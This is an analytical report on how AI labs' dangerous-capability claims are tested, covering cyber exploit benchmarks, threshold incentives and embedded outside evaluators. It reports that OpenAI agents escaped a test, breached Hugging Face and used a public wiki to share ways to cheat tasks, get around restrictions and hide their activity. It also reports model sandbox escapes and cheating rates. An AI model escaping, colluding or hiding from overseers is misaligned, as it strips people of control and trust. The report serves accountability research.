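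The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic warned that this flattering figure makes sense only in hindsight, because they had paid just under $20,000 for a thousand runs.

Anthropic held the model back at its own discretion. No published rule required it to, so outsiders had no stated threshold to check the decision against. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI, that cyberattacks were never a formal category in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and that the February 2026 version dropped them altogether.

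### The Firefox figure

Commentators repeatedly cited a test in which Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with about 1% for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Critics correctly objected that the test left out important browser defenses, a limitation Anthropic had stated in its system card.

According to the card, the test used crashes that Opus 4.6 had earlier found in Firefox 147. Anthropic and Mozilla, the browser's developer, worked together to fix them in the next version. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories and gave each model five attempts starting from each category, or 250 in all. The model worked on Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, inside a program that imitated one of the browser's processes. It earned full credit for reading a secret and copying it to another directory, which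 JavaScript alone can't do, and half credit for a crash it could partly control. The setup did not include the browser's process sandbox or its other defenses.

A sandbox confines the process that handles a web page, so that an attacker who takes over the process still can't reach the rest of the computer. Anthropic also ran a second version of the test without the two most useful bugs. *Firefox 147*, an unofficial transcription of the card's charts, gives these results:

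| Model | Full success, all bugs | Full or partial, all bugs | Full success, two bugs removed | Full or partial, two bugs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | about 0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |

The test had no sandbox, so the 72% is the rate at which the model completed only one stage of a browser attack. An attack on a real user would also have to get through the sandbox. But the omission can't explain the gap between the models, since all the models worked under the same conditions.

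The two bugs matter more because almost every successful attempt relied on them, whichever crash the model started from. Without them, the rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. The 250 attempts were therefore closer to many tries at two problems than to one try at each of 250 problems. The usual formula gives the 72.4% a standard error of 2.8 points, but this measures how consistently the model exploits these two bugs and is very little guide to how it would do on the next one. A less dramatic summary, also from Anthropic's card, is that Mythos Preview could fully exploit four different bugs, and Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably.

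The 72% still has some value as evidence, because an attacker needs only one bug that works, and picking the two best from a large pile is part of the skill. But the model may have remembered these bugs from its training data, since Mozilla had already fixed them. Carlini and colleagues cited this general problem as a reason to prefer tests on previously unknown flaws. They also described a separate case in which the model did get past a browser's sandbox, but readers in April could not confirm it.

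### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had early access to Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden marker. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025.

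AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. An attack on one range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of the model, which AISI tested in May, finished the first range in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten.

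These networks had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Anthropic's own card had reported similar limits, citing an outside tester who found that the model could not discover any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

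Willison (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying that version 150 of the browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was working with Anthropic, but it had little reason to inflate the number of flaws in its own product. The fixes confirm that the model could find many flaws, but they don't show how many of those it could have exploited.

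### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Four months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI issued a similar warning about Astra, a model it was then developing. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, said OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had placed any model at that level.

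A model reaches Critical if it can build working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI reported that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench but worried about contamination, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and escaped the browser's sandbox to reach the underlying computer, a step the Firefox 147 test had left out.

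Irregular, an outside evaluator, was more reserved. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI's definition depends on the word "hardened", which the two organizations may have defined differently. If Irregular's result was more accurate, OpenAI had overstated the danger of its model, even though a company trying to avoid the cost of safeguards would have reason to understate it.

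AISI's December tests supported OpenAI's rating. By then the institute had built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest of them, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model with a 75% success rate would succeed in all 12 about 3% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation.

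AISI said the result supported the Critical rating. It had tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result reflects the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer can get them to do. The network again had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI had not yet tested other labs' models on Zero Energy, so the result doesn't show how OpenAI compares with Anthropic.

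### What the tests settle about the charge

If Altman meant that Anthropic had invented the danger, the evidence is against him. AISI and Mozilla each confirmed part of Anthropic's claims, and OpenAI's models passed a harder test of the same kind within eight months.

It is less clear whether Anthropic exaggerated the size of the advance. On the Firefox test, Mythos Preview fully succeeded 90 times as often as Opus 4.6. On AISI's range, it completed 22 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Both figures are true, but a reader who saw only the first would expect a much larger difference than the second shows. AISI called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, which is milder than Carlini and colleagues' phrase, "a watershed moment for security". The claim about every major operating system and browser also goes well beyond anything AISI tested.

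None of this shows why Anthropic publicized the model's abilities. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that AISI's task was to measure those abilities, not to judge Anthropic's motives. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model, which counts against the idea that the announcement was only a promotion. A skeptic could answer that a company loses fewer sales by withholding a product if it can't yet serve everyone who wants it, and that the publicity helps sell the next product. People also have some reason for suspicion because OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 and the model turned out to be harmless. Mowshowitz replies in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI was taking a general precaution, whereas Anthropic was concerned about a specific ability.

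OpenAI's conduct in September also weakens the charge as a criticism of Anthropic in particular. OpenAI announced that Astra was dangerous and limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to selected testers. *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath* (Stan, 2026) reports that two days later the company listed cybersecurity among the fields in which Astra was "state-of-the-art". An accurate warning can also attract customers, particularly companies that want to find their own security flaws before attackers do. Outsiders can check whether the advertised danger matches the measured danger, which is more useful than asking what an executive privately hoped to gain.

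### Why a lab may avoid declaring a threshold crossed

Suppose two labs have equally dangerous models. The first declares that its model has crossed a threshold, so it has to pay for stronger safeguards, delay the release and turn away some customers. The second decides that its model falls just short of the threshold and sells it immediately. Unless someone can check the second lab's judgment, that lab benefits from underestimating the danger of its model.

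Anthropic's earlier policy gave the company a strong incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. The policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next threshold. Crossing one could therefore trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gave this incentive as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026, but they do not identify a case in which Anthropic acted on this incentive.

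The new policy drops the pause and turns some of the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. A declaration now commits Anthropic to less, so the company has less reason to withhold one, but the declaration also brings less protection. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They later accepted it because they would rather a company be honest about what it will do than make a promise it won't keep, and because Anthropic added regular risk reports. They still object that these reports rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

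Outsiders may have little evidence for checking a lab's judgment about a model, as Anthropic's judgment about AI research shows. Its February policy sets the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The previous threshold was lower: a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Six weeks after the change, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not cross the new threshold, though "with less confidence than for any prior model". Its main evidence was its staff's experience of working with the model, which did not seem close to replacing them, "especially relatively senior ones". Anthropic conceded that it was hard to make the basis for this judgment clear to others. The judgment may well be right, but it might have been harder to conclude that Mythos Preview fell below the old threshold,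 which concerned junior staff.

Labs don't always act on the incentive to doubt that a model is dangerous. OpenAI declared Astra Critical and delayed parts of its development. It also treated the model as possibly Critical as soon as it could not rule that rating out, as Anthropic had done with biological weapons. Labs that take this approach have much less to gain from doubt, because an inconclusive test no longer lets them proceed as if the model were safe.

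It does shift the pressure to deciding whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after its first warning, after concluding that its protections sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It reported that when it tested attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore failed to refuse about one in twelve, and the case for release rested partly on further layers of filtering and monitoring that outsiders would find harder to assess.

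### How weak testing lowers a score

A lab can also keep a model's score below a danger threshold by testing it weakly, even if it interprets every result correctly. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can by giving it good tools, enough time and computation, and clear instructions. A lab has good reason to do this well for a launch post, but less reason in a test for danger, where poor elicitation produces a lower score that is more convenient for the lab.

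The effect can be large because an attack is a chain of steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like AISI's first range, and the model must get each one right on the first try. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it finishes the whole attack 72% of the time (0.99³² ≈ 0.72). At 95% per step, it finishes only 19% of the time. A clumsy tool that lowered the model's success rate on each step by four percentage points would make a very dangerous model look mediocre.

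The amount of computation allowed in a test has a similar effect. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, in each attempt at The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more. A lab that stopped the same test at 10 million tokens could truthfully report a weaker result. Anthropic ran its own cyber tests of Mythos Preview at default effort, with the model's usual thinking mode off, although it provided a separate tool for thinking. The model still solved every task on one benchmark, and Anthropic declared it dangerous, but the same settings could change the conclusion for a model near a threshold.

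Outsiders can also test a model weakly without meaning to. Anthropic's card describes external researchers who asked Mythos Preview to rediscover five insights from an unpublished machine-learning project. Mythos Preview found four, and Opus 4.6 found two. The card calls the result a lower bound because the researchers had so little time.

A few failed attempts are weak evidence of safety, since an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. A report that a model "could not" do something should state the number of attempts and the resources used.

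### The German wiki incident

Labs also have to decide whether to report incidents their models have already caused. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it disclosed this publicly the day after it began working with Hugging Face on the breach. OpenAI did not disclose an earlier incident until outsiders had found it.

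On September 4, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, starting in May. The agents turned the site into a message board, where they exchanged ways to cheat on their tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups. Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they were apparently working on a test of web research.

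Researchers including Sydney Von Arx of the safety nonprofit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd found the edits while searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agents. They traced the activity to OpenAI through the names the agents used, server logs and repeated visits to the site by OpenAI employees. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some staff, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation.

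OpenAI called the allegation about its legal team false. It told Reuters that it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen, and that it had disclosed relevant incidents in good faith. It also disputed one expert's view that the agents had tried to hack the site. The next day it confirmed that the agents were its own. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the episode "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared", meaning earlier reports of agents using the internet in unintended ways. It added that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting such events, that its own practices needed to expand, and that it would soon publish a framework.

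OpenAI's point about the missing standard is reasonable. Labs had usually described misbehavior by models as a research finding, in system cards, and the wiki did not look like an ordinary security breach. OpenAI's claim of similarity is weaker, because the agents had coordinated for weeks on someone else's site and left its moderator to clean up after them. The setting was also new, and it suggested a risk that readers who knew only about Hugging Face could not have learned about. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that misbehavior might not be confined to cybersecurity tests, where labs deliberately ask models to attack things.

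The timing makes the omission worse, because on September 1, three days before the Reuters report, OpenAI had published its case for releasing Astra and promised to be transparent about the remaining risks. OpenAI discussed the Hugging Face breach and presented a test modeled on it, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went after off-limits systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none, but it did not mention the wiki. Readers deciding how much to trust the test would have wanted to know about those agents, even if OpenAI had no reason to think Astra would behave like them.

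Other labs also use this kind of information. In its system card of the same date, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The wiki incident was not yet public at the time. By September 9, independent researchers had found similar activity on several more websites, according to Fortune (2026).

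## What outside evaluators can settle

Anyone can buy access to a released model, test it and settle what it scores under stated conditions. Outside researchers also found the edits on DseWiki because OpenAI's agents had posted them on a public site. But most evidence about a model stays inside the company that made it, and outside evaluators need the company's permission to study unreleased models or how it trains its models. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let evaluators work inside the company.

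### Labs' claims and outside results

An outside result can differ from a lab's claim without contradicting it, because the evaluator may have measured something else. The table compares claims and results for the same or closely related models. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and combines the results into an index. Gray Swan, a security startup, measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated its figure from a private version of Anthropic's August risk report.

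| Claim | Outside result | Conditions | Main reason for any gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: o3 scores over 25% on FrontierMath | Epoch AI: about 10% | OpenAI tested a pre-release version with heavy computation, Epoch AI the released one | Different version, computation and problems |
| Meta: Muse Wonder is state of the art on agent tasks | Artificial Analysis: 44, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 | Broad index, without Muse Wonder Full | Different tests and a newer rival |
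| GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index | Epoch AI: 65% for Astra and 82% for Fable 5.2 on its own work tasks | Graded by hand | Open-ended work instead of benchmark questions |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra is its best-aligned model | Gray Swan: GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate | 25 scenarios, newer version of Astra | None: the result supports the claim |
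| Anthropic: AI speeds up its research, but not yet twofold | METR: 1.97 times, from one of Anthropic's own indicators | Internal records and interviews | Public wording firmer than the private report |

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on a livestream that existing models solved less than 2% of the mathematics problems in FrontierMath. He said OpenAI was getting over 25% with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, ran its own test of the released o3 and reported a score of about 10% on April 18, 2025.

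OpenAI and Epoch AI had not tested the same thing. According to Gülen's *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (2025), OpenAI had "tuned for speed" the version it released, and the December version had used more computation. Epoch AI also suspected that OpenAI had better software around the model. OpenAI may also have used an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290, according to GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025). With sets of that size, the standard error of the difference between the scores is about 3.7 points, so chance does not explain the 15-point gap.

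OpenAI's December results had included a lower-bound score for o3 that matched Epoch AI's, so the company had published a number that customers could reproduce, but Chen quoted the higher one. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure how much each difference contributed to the gap, because that would require running the December version with Epoch AI's setup and problems, and OpenAI never sold that version. Epoch AI had the same trouble with the smaller o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32%. "We lack full insight into their methods," Epoch AI wrote in a comment that *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reproduces.

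Artificial Analysis's index scores don't settle whether Meta was right to claim leading results on agent tasks in its launch post, *Muse Wonder* (October 2026). In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 on its index, 21 points below Fable 5.2. But Anthropic released Fable 5.2 four weeks after Meta made its claim, the index covers much more than agent tasks, and Artificial Analysis had scored the ordinary Muse Wonder, not the Full version. A buyer can conclude from the scores that Muse Wonder is not the best general model available. To check Meta's claim, someone would have to rerun its agent tests on the models that were available in October.

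Epoch AI produced both measurements in the third row. The two models roughly tie on its index, but Fable 5.2 led by 17 points in Hong's test on the group's daily work. Benchmark questions usually come with a clear goal and an automatic grader, whereas the research tasks required the models to decide what mattered. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for first attempts and miss the key findings. Another employer might see a different gap, because the test applied one small research group's standard, but a tie on an index is still poor evidence that two models will be equally useful at work.

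Gray Swan's results support OpenAI's claims about Astra's alignment. In its launch post, OpenAI called Astra its best-aligned model and said it had become better at limiting its own behavior. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) covers the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated in 0.8% of runs. Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Cheating is only one part of alignment, and the tracker compares Astra with rivals, while OpenAI had compared it with its own earlier models. Still, a high cheating rate would have undermined OpenAI's claims. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests likewise supported the "Critical" rating OpenAI had given Astra.

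### The right version, and enough time

The version an evaluator should test depends on the question. A customer wants to know about the model on sale, so Epoch AI was right to test the released o3. Someone worried about accidents inside a lab needs tests of earlier versions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints of o3 (copies saved during training) and the final candidates for release.

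Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version of a model comes too late. It points out that the behavior behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development. A lab may also use a model internally for months before releasing it. The risk depends partly on things that no test of the model can reveal, such as whether the lab's monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. Apollo Research does external testing and would gain from more of it, but the Hugging Face breach is a good example of the problem it describes.

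Having the right version does not help evaluators much if they lack time to study it. METR complained in April 2025 that it had relatively little time to test o3 and o4-mini before their release, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected more elicitation work to produce higher scores, so its results were only a lower bound. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

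Evaluators also need to be independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the requirements, and defines independence partly as owning no shares in the lab. That leaves out dependence on access, which evaluators can do little without and which the lab decides whether to renew. An evaluator that expects to return next year has some reason to be tactful, even if it takes no money.

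### Who owned FrontierMath

Private tasks protect a test from contamination only if the labs can't see them, and OpenAI could see those in FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. It had the problems and their solutions, except for 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI could test any model on FrontierMath and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else.

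Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement in December. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians. Even when it first named OpenAI as a partner, it did not explain who owned the problems or who had seen the solutions.

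The 25% score drew suspicion. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, according to The Decoder, and its staff had publicly described the benchmark as "strongly held out". Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch AI, thought the score was "legit" but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had finished its own tests. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer quotes Glazer's statement and criticizes the secrecy.

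Epoch AI's later result is some evidence that OpenAI kept its word. If OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions, the released model would probably have done well on those problems, but it solved only about one in ten. The released version was different from the earlier one, so this is not conclusive. A lab can also benefit from owning a test without training on it, for example by reading the problems and choosing tools that suit them.

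The 50 problems with withheld solutions allow a direct check for cheating, though a set this small can reveal only a large advantage. Epoch AI was still finalizing the set when it explained the arrangement. Suppose a model can really solve 10% of the problems and leaked solutions raise its score on the other 250 to 25%. The 15-point gap between the two sets would be about three standard errors, which is hard to dismiss as chance. If the leak added only 5 points, the gap would be about one standard error and could easily be chance.

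OpenAI later commissioned harder problems for FrontierMath. OpenAI's funding of the benchmark is now public, so readers can take it into account. Readers could not do so when Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, because Epoch AI did not yet have permission to name OpenAI. By the time of the o3 announcement, readers could learn that OpenAI was a partner, but not that it had most of the solutions.

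### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results on August 27. OpenAI called the exercise the first of its kind (OpenAI, 2025). It tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each lab relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the other's testers so that filters would not hide how the models themselves behaved.

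OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were easier than o3 and o4-mini to trick into answering forbidden requests. On factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more false statements. Anthropic tested the models in long, high-stakes simulated conversations. It found o3 better aligned overall than its own Claude Opus 4, according to VentureBeat, but was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more likely to help with harmful requests.

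Each lab published results that made the other look better on some tests. This is good evidence that competitors can check each other fairly, at least when they agree on the exercise in advance and neither is using it to launch a product. The exercise also let each lab see how its models did on tests it had not designed and could not have trained them to pass.

Anthropic and OpenAI's tests of each other's models had considerable limits. Each lab chose which tests to run, and knew better how to get good performance from its own models than from the other's. Anthropic noted that designing test scenarios involves too many choices for any single team to cover, and that its simulations did not resemble ordinary use. The labs tested only released models, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out. They did not check the capability scores in each other's launch posts, which the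 labs usually argue about.

Neither company appears to have published a second round. In early 2026, a single outside body, METR, carried out a broader exercise. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. xAI did not take part. Unlike mutual testing, this design lets a lab have an unreleased model tested without showing it to a competitor. The companies had to approve what METR disclosed, but METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, they had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

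### Evaluators inside the labs

After the Hugging Face breach became public, Anthropic promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. On September 12, 2026, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Anthropic announced its arrangement on October 15. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and gives its other evaluators less access and narrower publishing rights.

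A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo Research published its own account of the terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) collects the terms for all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

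| Arrangement | Scope and access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and researchers | Redaction of confidential information, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, raw reasoning and selected internal tests | Redaction, and no results about internal-only models |
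| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Redaction of confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Goodfire will publish some findings |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles for outside assessment OpenAI set out in September included time to fix problems before a report appears. Security researchers work this way because a report on how to get around a safeguard helps attackers until the lab has repaired it. But a delay can also keep bad news from coming out until after a launch. METR's first report from its work with Anthropic came out seven days after the assessment ended.

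Transluce's terms with OpenAI combine several restrictions. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access, and Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce gets to study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish what it learns about that model. In return, it can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals and redactions affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report without redactions. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

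In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx, whose nonprofit helped trace the wiki edits, said that OpenAI's outside assessors had very narrow access and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomed the program and the choice of evaluators but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. He is right on the published terms, because Altman promised the access of an employee and the assessors have something closer to that of a contractor with a defined job.

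The four assessors are not equally independent. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, and notes a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. Goodfire may still find and help fix serious faults, but its work will mainly inform OpenAI, and outsiders should not treat it as a check on OpenAI's public claims.

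### What METR could tell the public

METR's work at Anthropic gives the first good idea of what deep access can produce. Its staff spent eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, measuring how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the effort equaled about two and a half people working full time, and METR took no payment. The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on training, hiring and unreleased models, but did not ask to try those models.

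METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear definition of success. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. One basis for the estimate was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, on which progress had sped up 1.9 times, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. The lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because other labs tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

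METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can't check that evidence. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

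Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a competitor would learn a lot from a list of which methods worked. It also means that competition limits what an evaluator can prove to the public. For example, OpenAI would presumably like to know whether Anthropic's research is really accelerating, but it is one of the readers Anthropic most wants to keep the evidence from.

METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. Both statements are compatible with the same estimate,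 but they leave very different impressions. The factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for AI research at a doubling of the pace of progress.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Without the private report, METR would have had much less basis for disagreeing. Its estimate that the pace of progress had doubled doesn't settle whether the models crossed the threshold, because METR compared recent progress with the pace since March 2024 and Anthropic's policy uses the pace from 2018 to 2024.

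An evaluator's review can also change what a lab publishes. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that were left out of the public version of Anthropic's February risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, so readers could see what had changed. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the update described.

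Better access would still leave some disagreements open. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) warns against talking about "verifying" safety claims when researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Labs report alignment scores, but Cotra, who works at METR, notes that training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. An evaluator can therefore confirm that a score is accurate without knowing what it shows about the model. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that other researchers can argue about it and develop standards. On that view, a report with most of its evidence redacted is useful mainly to readers who already trust METR.

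A formal audit would need an agreed standard to check claims against. METR had no such standard when it assessed research speed, and its staff did not all agree on the answer.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, who can tell them which records exist and which questions they have not asked. In October 2026, such contact became the subject of a dispute at OpenAI. On October 1, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. In an open letter on October 8, the three denied mishandling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

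OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", that the three had breached trust, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, according to Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

The researchers describe the events differently. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators, including METR, that investigated the Hugging Face breach. Korbak reported being dismissed, according to the explanation given at the time, over how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable to the humans who monitor them. The letter says that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing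 material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

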